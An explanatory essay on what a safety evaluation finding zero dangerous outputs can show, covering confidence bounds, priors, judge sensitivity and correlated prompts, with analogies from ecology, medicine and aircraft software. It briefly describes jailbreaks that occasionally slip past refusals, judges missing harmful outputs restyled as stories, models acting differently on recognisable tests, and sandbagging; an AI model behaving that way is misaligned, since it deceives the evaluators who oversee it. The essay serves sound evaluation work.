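# When a safety test finds nothing: telling a model that cannot do something dangerous from one that rarely does

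## What it can mean when a test finds no dangerous behaviour

AI companies, government institutes and outside researchers test language models for dangerous behaviour, usually before release. In a typical test, the model gets a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, and a person or a program checks each output for dangerous behaviour, such as working instructions for a chemical weapon or an attempt to switch off monitoring software. Often they find none. The model may be unable to produce the behaviour, or it may produce it too rarely to appear in a test of that size.

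The difference matters because a deployed model handles far more queries than a test includes. If a behaviour has probability p at each opportunity, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n opportunities is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If the rate is one in a million, the behaviour has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 prompts and a 63% chance of appearing over a million uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual evaluation at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day.

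Most of those queries have nothing to do with weapons or monitoring software, so the relevant n is the number of opportunities for the behaviour. Suppose only one query in 100,000 provides an opportunity. A billion queries a day then contain 10,000 opportunities, and a behaviour that occurs once per million opportunities has about a 1% chance of appearing on any given day. Over a year the chance is about 97%.

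### Terms

The *target behaviour* is the dangerous behaviour that a test looks for, defined precisely enough that each output either shows it or does not. A *trial* is one independent opportunity for the target behaviour to occur, either one response to one prompt or one whole run of an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions). The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether an output shows the target behaviour.

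The *per-prompt probability* is the probability that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the target behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability. The *failure rate* is the probability that a trial shows that behaviour when its prompt is drawn from a stated distribution of inputs. If each prompt gets one response, the failure rate is the average of the per-prompt probabilities over that distribution.

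Very different models can have the same failure rate. In one hypothetical model, one prompt in 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of producing the dangerous behaviour each time it is run, and all other prompts have practically no chance. In another, one prompt in a million produces the behaviour every time. Both models have a failure rate of one in a million, and both will almost certainly pass a test of 1,000 prompts with one response each. If the evaluator then samples 10,000 responses to each of the same 1,000 prompts, the first model will probably fail, with about ten failures for each susceptible prompt in the set. The second will almost certainly pass again, because the set is very unlikely to include a prompt that triggers the behaviour, and sampling more responses to the other prompts won't reveal it.

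Scattered weak spots do occur. Jones and colleagues found many prompts with per-prompt probabilities above zero but below 0.01. These included attempted jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that the model refused on most samples but occasionally answered with useful instructions.

### Four explanations of a zero

A count of zero has four possible explanations:

- The model cannot produce the target behaviour.
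- The model can produce it, but does so rarely on the inputs in the test, and it did not happen in the trials run.
- The model produces it on inputs that the test did not contain.
- The model produced it during the test and the judge missed it.

A test can find nothing for more than one reason at once. For example, a model may behave dangerously only rarely on the tested prompts but often on some others, and the judge may miss half the cases.

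Safety tests often leave out relevant inputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues judge that evaluations before release generally cover too little, represent real use poorly and are recognisable as tests. If a model behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test, a recognisable test cannot show how it responds to prompts that don't. To address these problems, they take anonymised conversations with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply.

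Missed cases are harder to notice, since nobody reads thousands of outputs that the judge has already passed. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) checked four publicly available judge models against human labels and found that they passed between 2% and 50% of harmful responses as safe. The researchers then had another model rewrite the same responses in the style of a story. Human readers gave the stories the same labels as the originals, but the share that one judge missed rose from 12% to 36%. The sample held only 50 harmful responses, so the rise amounts to 12 responses and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The increase is still worrying for anyone interpreting a test that found nothing. If a model produces three harmful outputs and the judge has an independent 50% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses all three is one in eight. If the model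 writes all three in a style that the judge handles badly, the misses are correlated and the chance is higher.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a more dramatic result, that the accuracy of judges often falls to near chance when the attacks, models and topics differ from those used to validate the judges. But its human labellers read only responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, because labelling the others would have used up the budget, so the finding is mostly about false alarms. When a test finds zero cases, there are no flagged responses to check, and the only doubt is whether the judge missed harmful responses among those nobody read.

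### Structural zeros and sampling zeros

Ecologists have long faced this problem. If a biologist visits a hillside and sees no snakes, it may be that none live there. The count is then a *structural zero*, meaning a zero from something that cannot produce the event, however many times it is observed. Or snakes may live there but have stayed out of sight. The count is then a *sampling zero*, meaning a zero from something that can produce the event but did not while it was being observed.

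Kery (2002), in *Inferring the absence of a species*, used 645 visits to 87 sites in a study of three European snakes to work out how many empty visits justify treating a site as unoccupied. At a site with a small population of asp vipers, one visit had a 0.23 chance of finding the species. If vipers are present, the chance of 12 empty visits in a row is therefore 0.77¹², or about 4%, so Kery asks for 12 visits before assuming absence with 95% confidence. For the smooth snake, with a 0.09 chance per visit, the number is 34. The chance that vipers are present after 12 empty visits is a different quantity, because it also depends on how likely they were to be there beforehand.

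The calculation needs a detection rate, which Kery estimated from sites where the species was known to live. An evaluator who has found no dangerous behaviour in a model has no known cases from which to estimate that rate. The calculation also assumes a smallest population worth looking for. A species half as easy to find needs about twice as many visits, and no number of visits rules out one that is arbitrarily hard to find. Similarly, trials with no dangerous behaviour put an upper limit on how often the model produces it but never lower that limit to zero, so counting alone cannot show that a zero is structural (the model cannot produce the behaviour) rather than a sampling zero (it rarely does).

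*What does a zero mean?* (Blasco-Moreno, Pérez-Casany and colleagues, 2019) adds a category of false zeros, which come from an observer's mistakes or from looking at the wrong time or place. In a safety test, observer error corresponds to a judge that misses cases, and looking in the wrong place corresponds to a test without the right inputs. The paper also warns that a structural zero and a design error can be hard to tell apart, because the answer depends on the question under study. In AI testing, for example, a model with no internet connection will never copy its files to an outside server. That zero is structural if the product also has no connection, but if the product has one, the evaluator looked in the wrong place.

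### What "cannot" means for a language model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, and its output layer converts the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An exponential is always positive, so every token has a positive probability under plain sampling, which draws each token from the full distribution. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it is also positive, unless rounding in the computer's arithmetic produces a zero.

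Training also discourages a model from giving any word a probability of zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains that the penalty for a word that appears in the training text is −log P, where P is the model's probability for that word. The penalty grows without limit as P approaches zero, so a model does better in training if it gives every word a little probability.

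The size of the probability matters, not just whether it is above zero, because every language model, and even a program that picks tokens at random, has some chance of writing any text. Take two invented models and a request for a dangerous procedure. The first has learned the procedure but almost always refuses: one response in 10,000 does not open with a refusal, and half of those give the procedure correctly. Its per-prompt probability is 5 in 100,000. The second never refuses but has not learned the procedure, so it has to guess 20 details, each with ten equally plausible options. Its per-prompt probability is 10⁻²⁰. A test of 1,000 trials will probably record zero for both (the chance is about 95% for the model that refuses). A billion such requests would produce the procedure about 50,000 times from the refusing model and almost certainly never from the guessing model.

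*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on reasoning, makes a similar division using two thresholds on the probability of success. Success is statistically impossible below the lower threshold, which is close to zero, and the model solves the task reliably above the higher one. Someone measuring useful skills can dismiss successes between the two thresholds as lucky guesses, but a safety evaluator cannot if a single success would do serious harm.

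Exact zeros come from the set-up around the model. Many systems use truncated sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero and rescales what remains. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens; top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a document that starts with "Donald", for which the older model GPT-2 gives the next word "Trump" a probability of 0.96. With p at 0.95, the probability of every other continuation drops to zero. Likewise, if the opening token of a refusal has probability 0.96, top-p sampling at 0.95 makes any other opening impossible, while plain sampling from the same model allows one in 4% of responses. An evaluator who tests with truncation therefore learns little about a product that runs without it. Even with truncation, the zero applies only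 to that prompt, because a different prompt changes the probabilities and so can change which tokens are kept.

A restricted output format or a missing tool can also make the rate of dangerous behaviour exactly zero. A model that can only answer A, B, C or D cannot write a recipe, and one without an email tool cannot send email. The rate is guaranteed to stay at zero only while the restriction is in place.

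Whether a model can do something dangerous also depends on its inputs. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) proves, within a particular theoretical framework, that for any behaviour with a non-zero probability there are prompts that trigger it, with a probability that rises with the length of the prompt. The theorem does not show how to find these prompts. Some prompts would also trigger the behaviour in a model that knows nothing about the subject, for example by including the dangerous instructions and asking the model to repeat them. A sensible definition of the target behaviour excludes such cases by counting only what the model adds.

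Finally, what a negative result means depends on how much effort someone could put into getting the behaviour out of the model. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) separates latent capabilities, which prompting or steering (altering the model's internal activity as it runs) can bring out, from absent ones, which the model can acquire only by further training. This distinction may be the wrong one for safety purposes, because if outsiders can download and retrain a model, they may easily be able to add an absent capability with a few hours of training.

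*Incapacity* should therefore mean that no input or method within a stated budget of effort makes the model produce the target behaviour. Unless the budget is stated, the claim that a model "cannot" do something has no definite meaning.

### Ability and inclination

A model that refuses may know exactly how to do what it refuses to do. One long-standing account in philosophy treats ability as a conditional: someone is able to do a thing if they would succeed on trying. For a model, "trying" need not imply anything about a mind. It can mean that the output is a recognisable attempt at the task instead of a refusal or a change of subject. The per-prompt probability then splits in two:

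P(target behaviour) = P(attempt) × P(success, given an attempt)

A refusal is evidence only about how likely a model is to attempt something. If a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test, the test doesn't show whether it would have succeeded had it tried. A jailbreak mainly raises the probability of an attempt, while better tools mainly raise the probability of success. A jailbreak is therefore more likely to change the result if the model had refused, and better tools are more likely to change it if the model had lacked the ability. Sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability on a test, makes these cases harder to tell apart because the output looks like an honest failed attempt.

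In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) define propensities as a model's systematic tendencies, and say that existing tests often confuse them with capability or refusal. They made their own questions easy enough that the answers would reflect the model's propensities and not the limits of its ability. A test of ability needs to ensure instead that reluctance doesn't limit the model's performance.

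Suppressing a model's inclination to do something dangerous leaves its ability to do it in place. Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, studied safety training that changes a model's outputs but largely preserves what it can do, combined with filters of limited computing power. Giving the filters more computing power lowered the estimated rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero.

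Some dangerous behaviours require only abilities the model plainly has. An agent that can delete files can delete the wrong ones, and a model that writes fluent prose can write a lie. When a test for sabotage or deception finds nothing, inability is therefore almost never the reason, and the evaluator should examine how often the behaviour might occur and on what inputs. Inability is a plausible explanation mainly when the behaviour takes scarce knowledge or skill, as with weapons or difficult cyberattacks.

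### The order of the questions

The protocol that Blasco-Moreno and colleagues recommend to ecologists begins by classifying the zeros and removing as many false ones as possible, and turns to statistical models only afterwards. The same order suits a safety test:

1. Would the judge have recognised the target behaviour? The evaluator can find out by giving it outputs that certainly show the behaviour, in several styles.
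2. Did the inputs, tools and sampling settings resemble those of real use?
3. Given the number of trials, how high could the failure rate on those inputs still be?
4. Does the behaviour appear when skilled people try hard to bring it out?
5. If it still does not appear, is there independent reason to think that the model lacks something it would need?

Each answer relies on the ones before it. If the judge misses half of all cases, 1,000 trials provide only about as much evidence as 500 trials with a judge that misses none. A failure rate measured on the wrong inputs does not apply to deployment, however many trials are run. The later questions also take more work to answer, and a single confirmed case at any stage shows that the model can produce the dangerous behaviour. An evaluator who has to stop after the third question can still report an upper limit on the failure rate for the inputs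 tested and the judge used, but cannot yet conclude that the model is incapable of the behaviour.

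## The highest failure rate that zero cases still allow

Suppose a test runs n independent trials on inputs from one distribution, the target behaviour never occurs, and the judge would have caught it if it had. If the failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. In 100 trials, a failure rate of 0.1% would produce no failures about 90% of the time, while a rate of 10% would almost always produce at least one. By convention, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing no failures is 5%.

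### The rule of three

The limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives a shortcut. It becomes n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated it for surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They applied the rule to published series in which no patient had died or lost a limb through injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100. The second figure is higher only because that series was smaller. The rule is accurate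 even for small samples. For 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

The exact limit is a special case of the Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use that interval to bound the probability that a model answers a fixed prompt harmfully. Their version is two-sided, so it splits the permitted 5% error equally between the upper and lower limits. With no cases, the upper limit at a nominal 95% is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 520 trials with no cases, that gives 0.71%, against 0.57% from the one-sided formula. The lower limit is zero and cannot be too high, so half of the permitted error goes unused and the interval actually gives 97.5% confidence, as GraphPad's *The meaning of "95% confidence" when the numerator is zero* explains.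 Either version is sound, but evaluators need to state which one they used.

The error bars often reported with benchmark scores don't work when a test finds no failures. They are based on the central limit theorem, and their width is proportional to √(x(1 − x)/n), where x is the observed failure rate and n is the number of trials. When x is zero, the width is also zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns of this problem and recommends other intervals for small tests.

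A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. The calculation is invalid if an evaluator reruns the test after seeing a failure and reports only a run with none. If the true failure rate is at the zero-failure limit of about 3/n, one run has a 5% chance of showing no failures, and the chance that at least one of three runs shows none is 14%.

Changing the model after a failure also restarts the count of tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse this can make the program. The only direct evidence against a new fault is a long run without failures after the repair. Retraining a model to remove one failure can similarly change its responses to other prompts.

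### From the test to deployment

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model responds safely to all of them, its failure rate on such prompts could still be as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the limit is 0.1%. At that rate, a billion opportunities of the same kind would produce a million failures. These are only the highest rates compatible with the results, so the true rate could be zero.

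The same arithmetic shows how large a test must be. At most one expected failure in N uses means a failure rate no higher than 1/N. Setting 3/n equal to 1/N gives n = 3N, so a billion uses require about three billion clean trials. This standard is fairly weak, because a model with one expected failure has a 63% chance of failing at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a rate below about 0.05/N, and the test then needs about 58N clean trials.

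*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by researchers at RAND, an American research institute, that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles.

### What 95% confidence means

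The 95% describes how often the method works. If evaluators ran many tests and calculated a limit from each, at least 95% of the limits would be at or above the true rate. A clean result does not mean that a particular model has a 95% chance of being below its limit, because that chance also depends on which failure rates were likely before the test, as with Kery's vipers.

Suppose a company tests 100 models with 299 trials each. Ninety of them have a failure rate of 1%, and the other ten have a rate of one in a million. If a model has no failures in 299 trials, the limit is just under 1%. About 5% of the worse models, or four or five, will have no failures, and almost certainly all ten of the better ones will have none. So nearly a third of the models with clean results have a failure rate above the limit. The method is still wrong about only four or five of the 100 models, as promised,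 but all of its errors are among the clean results.

### The chance that the next trials are clean

To calculate a probability for one model, an evaluator has to start with a prior, a distribution that states how plausible each failure rate was before the test. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule turns it into a distribution with density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of N more clean trials over that distribution gives

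∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ dp = (n + 1)/(n + N + 1)

If N equals n, the chance that the next N uses are all clean is about one half, so a model that has just completed 3,000 clean trials has about an even chance of completing another 3,000 without a failure. Its chance of completing a billion more without a failure is about three in a million. To be 95% sure that the next N uses are clean, N can be no more than about n/19, which is roughly 158 uses after 3,000 clean trials.

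This is consistent with the rule of three. A model whose failure rate is exactly 3/n has only a 5% chance of another n clean trials, but after a clean test most of the probability lies on rates well below 3/n, which raise the average chance to one half.

Littlewood and Strigini applied the formula, with N = 1, to a different kind of track record, in which every system built with some method has turned out to be reliable enough. After n successes in a row, the chance that the next system also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose last eight models all proved safe, that is nine in ten. Even this is generous, because the calculation treats each new model as another draw from the same process, and a new model may differ from earlier ones in ways that matter.

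### How much depends on the prior

Under a uniform prior, the 95% limit is about 3/(n + 1), practically the same as the rule of three. But a uniform prior treats failure rates above 50% as just as likely as rates below it, which few people would believe of a model trained to refuse.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the choice of prior matters. It revisits Hanley and Lippman-Hand's example of a dye for medical scans. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the first 167 patients to receive a new one had no reactions. The uniform prior puts the 95% limit at 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also often use to represent ignorance, puts it at 1.1%, and other priors in the same family can put it as close to zero as one likes. The limit depends heavily on the prior because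 the data contain no failures, and these differences would hardly matter if there were plenty.

Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. They chose one with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old dye's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk fell to 0.022% and the 95% limit to 0.11%. The estimate fell sevenfold on weak evidence, because even at the old dye's risk there was a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Most of the fall comes from the shape of the prior. Most of its probability is extremely close to zero, and most of its average comes from a thin tail of high risks, which a few trials without a reaction are enough to remove. An evaluator who bases a prior on an earlier model's failure rate could get the same reassuring result, so it is worth checking what the prior assumes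 about very low rates.

Taking the upper limit as a cautious estimate can also mislead. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive after about 13,000 negative results in a screening programme. Using the rule-of-three limit for the rate of false alarms gave the baby only about a 2% chance of having the disease. Using the average rate under a prior based on expert advice gave 5%. A similar mistake is possible in AI testing. Suppose an old model had no failures in 300 trials, which gives a limit of 1%, and its replacement fails three times in 3,000. The new model's observed rate of 0.1% is well below the old model's limit, but the old model's true rate may also have been far below that limit.

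Engineers who assess self-driving cars have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a method that requires less prior knowledge. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that an assessor can rarely justify a complete prior but may be able to justify part of one. The method then uses the prior that fits this part and gives the least confidence in the claim being assessed.

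Suppose an evaluator is 50% sure, from other evidence, that a model's failure rate is at most one in 10,000, and wants to claim that it is at most one in 1,000. The prior least favourable to this claim puts half the probability exactly at one in 10,000 and the other half just above one in 1,000. A test of 3,000 trials would produce no failures 74% of the time at the lower rate and 5% of the time at the higher one. After a test with no failures, confidence in the claim is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or about 94%. If the evaluator had started only 10% sure, the same result would bring confidence to 62%.

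### The limit in safety-critical software

Makers of aircraft software faced this problem long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini considered that reasonable because, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

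Showing that a program meets the requirement is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that, without useful prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failing. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failing, it must first have run that long, about 114,000 years, without a failure.

They also asked how strong a prior belief would make up for a short test. In one of their examples, an assessor wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without one. The assessor has to put that chance at 46% before the test, so the test raises it by only four percentage points.

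Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for 1.1 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the average wait would still be 114 years. They found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in real use but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the average wait for a single copy falls to about 1.3 years.

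Language models have some of the same advantage. Evaluators can run many copies at once without waiting for users to send queries, so a million trials of a short response is a realistic test, unlike a million flights. But a person or program has to check every output, and Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. About 20 years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts were now about the software that ran the tests and the method for deciding whether each output was correct. A large test of a language model also provides weaker evidence when its trials resemble one another or its judge makes mistakes.

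Two safeguards may fail together more often than their separate failure rates suggest. If a model and its monitor each fail once in 1,000 cases, both would fail in the same case only once in a million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested whether failures are independent in ordinary software. It compared 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. According to Littlewood and Strigini, one reason is that some inputs are hard for every version. A prompt that misleads a model may likewise mislead its monitor. Confirming that joint failures are as rare as one in a million takes about three million trials of the combined system without a failure.

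British guidance for nuclear plants did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so designers had to add separate protection. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. An aviation standard set no numerical targets for software errors, because no available method could verify them, and relied on good engineering practice. Littlewood and Strigini objected that good practice does not show that a system is as reliable as required. Some engineers they respected thought the numbers tempted people to deceive themselves, while others saw the impossibility of proof as a defence of existing certification. Littlewood and Strigini replied that a calculation is useful when it reveals weak grounds for confidence, and that people can then decide whether to accept the risk. That seems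 right for AI too, provided that the people deciding see the number.

Another option is to release a system gradually and treat its early use as further testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes such a scheme for self-driving cars, by Bishop and colleagues. It keeps use low at first and expands it as the cars run longer without failure. Under the uniform prior, a developer who starts with 3,000 clean trials and doubles the total at each stage has about an even chance of getting through any one stage without a failure. Reaching a billion trials takes about 18 doublings, and the chance of getting through all of them is still three in a million. Gradual release therefore makes the first failure likely to come while few people are using the system, but does not prevent it. This helps if the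 harm is small enough to tolerate once and if somebody notices it.

### How far a clean result should shift belief

An upper limit shows which failure rates a clean test makes implausible. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the result favours one possible rate over another. It is the probability of the result under one rate divided by its probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

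Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the ratio to judge safety tests. For a higher rate p and a lower rate s, the likelihood ratio of n clean trials is

[(1 − p)/(1 − s)]ⁿ

Kaur sets s at half of p because developers often report that a new model has halved the rate of harmful responses. With 520 trials, p at one in 1,000 and s at one in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77. If the two rates were equally plausible before the test, the clean result lowers the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

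This result depends heavily on the alternative rate used for comparison. It is hard to separate two rates with 520 prompts when they differ only by a factor of two and both would usually produce no failures. If the alternative is a rate of zero, the ratio is 0.59 and the probability falls to 37%, and an alternative of one in a million gives practically the same answer. For small rates, the ratio against half the rate is roughly the square root of the ratio against zero, so Kaur's comparison needs about twice as many trials to shift the odds by the same amount.

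The table gives the number of clean trials needed at four failure rates. The columns comparing a rate with half that rate come from Kaur, as does the column for a 5% chance of a clean test. The last column uses the same formula but compares each rate with zero.

| Failure rate | Chance of a clean test below 5% | Odds shift 2 times, against half the rate | Odds shift 10 times, against half the rate | Odds shift 100 times, against half the rate | Odds shift 10 times, against zero |
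|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 138 | 458 | 915 | 230 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 | 2,302 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 | 23,025 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 | 230,258 |

The shift in odds an evaluator needs depends on how much harm a wrong decision would do. Whichever column the evaluator uses, a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. That is enough to rule out a rate of one in 100 by any of these standards, but a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 12% chance of a clean result. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as the largest feasible test. For any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result from a test that size would shift the odds toward half that rate by less than a factor of two. The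 100,000-trial limit is an assumption about budgets, and cheaper models and judges would raise it.

Comparing two models takes even more trials. By Kaur's calculation, an evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Ruling out a 1% rate in a single model takes only 299 clean trials.

### One failure against a clean test

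Kaur also compares a clean test with a test containing one failure as evidence for distinguishing a failure rate from half that rate. With 520 trials, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is 1.33 in 1,000. One failure is stronger evidence when the higher rate is below that, and a clean test is stronger when it is above. Kaur presents the clean test's advantage at higher rates as a point in favour of ordinary benchmarks.

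At a failure rate of 1%, an evaluator would expect about five failures in 520 trials, and at 0.5%, between two and three. A test with only one failure therefore supports the lower rate, though less strongly than a clean test does. Kaur notes that both results support the lower rate when the higher rate is above about 2.7 in 1,000, twice the crossing rate. Below that point, a single failure supports the higher rate. A clean test outweighs an opposing failure only when the higher rate is between 1.33 and 2.7 in 1,000.

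One genuine failure rules out a rate of zero, however many other trials are clean. A developer comparing two versions of a product may care that one fails half as often as the other, but someone asking whether a model can do something dangerous should give far more weight to the confirmed failure.

Kaur goes further on that question of ability, arguing that a clean result has a likelihood ratio of about 1 "whatever n is", because a model that can produce the behaviour but rarely does would usually pass too. This holds only while np, the expected number of failures, is small. If a capable model would fail once in 1,000 trials, 3,000 clean trials have a likelihood ratio of 0.05, or 20-to-1 evidence against such a model. 10,000 clean trials give evidence of about 20,000 to 1.

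Kaur's argument is stronger when nobody knows how often a capable model would fail. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produced harmful outputs for many more queries, so very low but non-zero rates are a realistic possibility. If half of all capable models would fail once in 1,000 trials and the other half once in a billion, the likelihood ratio for "capable" against "incapable" is about 0.52 after 3,000 clean trials and still 0.50 after 30,000. The ratio barely falls because 30,000 trials are too few to distinguish a model that fails once in a billion trials from one that never fails.

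## Checking that the trials, the scoring and the inputs support the bound

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the judge catches every case, and that the test inputs come from the distribution the claim is about. Safety tests rarely meet all of these conditions. An evaluator can account for related prompts or missed cases by measuring their effect and adjusting the bound. Unrepresentative inputs are harder to correct for, because the evaluator has no results for the inputs that weren't tested.

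### Related prompts

Test writers often produce prompts from templates or by rewording one request several times. If a model refuses one version of a request for a phishing email, it will probably refuse the other nine, so ten versions provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of each household. They correct for it with the *design effect*:

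design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of related prompts in each group, and r is the correlation between outcomes within a group. The correlation is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if all prompts in a group always share the same outcome. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent trials that would measure the failure rate just as precisely.

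Kaur applies this correction to safety benchmarks. If a test has 520 prompts in groups of ten and the correlation r is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the effective sample size is 274. With no failures, the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 1.1%. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, the effective sample size is 153 and the limit is about 1.9%.

These limits are rough, because the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of seeing no failures. Kaur recommends a *beta-binomial model* instead. It gives each group its own failure rate, drawn from a distribution with mean p and a spread that depends on r. The chance that a group of m prompts produces no failures is then

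(1 − p) × (1 − pS/(S + 1)) × … × (1 − pS/(S + m − 1)), where S = (1 − r)/r

With r at 0.1, S is 9. The first prompt in a group contributes a factor of 1 − p, as an independent trial would, but the tenth contributes only 1 − p/2, because nine clean results are already evidence that the group has a low failure rate. Ten prompts count as about seven independent trials, so 520 count as about 364, and the limit is 0.82%. The rough method was too pessimistic here, though both methods give a higher limit than the uncorrected 0.57%.

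An evaluator can't estimate r from a test with no failures, because all the outcomes are the same. They have to estimate it from other data, such as the results of an earlier model that failed on some of the same prompts, or report the limit for several values of r. In the worst case r is 1, so the 520 prompts count as 52 trials and the limit is 5.6%.

Several responses to one prompt also form a group. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from the AI company Anthropic. Out of 328 prompts, four produced a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts with a harmful response. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of harmful responses. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt, there could have been anywhere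 from four to 20. Users receive responses, so a claim about deployment needs the rate per response, which the published figures are not enough to calculate.

The choice of unit matters just as much when a test finds nothing. If all 1,640 responses had been harmless, treating them as independent would have given a limit of 0.18%, while counting each prompt once would have given 0.91%.

Expert red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) adapt each prompt to the model's last reply, so their prompts are an extreme case of related trials. Kaur counts a whole red-teaming campaign as one trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. A second trial would mean starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information. Kaur reviewed nine safety disclosures from leading developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact total.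 None of the nine reported how strongly the trials were correlated.

### Cases the judge misses

Suppose the judge catches a fraction s of true cases, its *sensitivity*. A trial then produces a flagged case with probability ps, so the rule of three limits ps to about 3/n, which gives

p ≈ 3/(ns)

For 520 independent trials, the limit is 0.64% if the judge catches 90% of cases and 1.15% if it catches half.

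To measure s, an evaluator can mix outputs known to show the target behaviour in with the ordinary ones, without telling the judge, and count how many of them it flags. This gives an estimate of s, which is more precise when more cases are planted. If the judge catches 45 out of 50, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true figure could be as low as 78%. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in the final limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error in both the lower limit on s and the upper limit on the rate of flagged cases. The upper limit on the rate of flagged cases is then 0.71%, and dividing it by 0.78 gives an upper limit of 0.91% on the failure rate.

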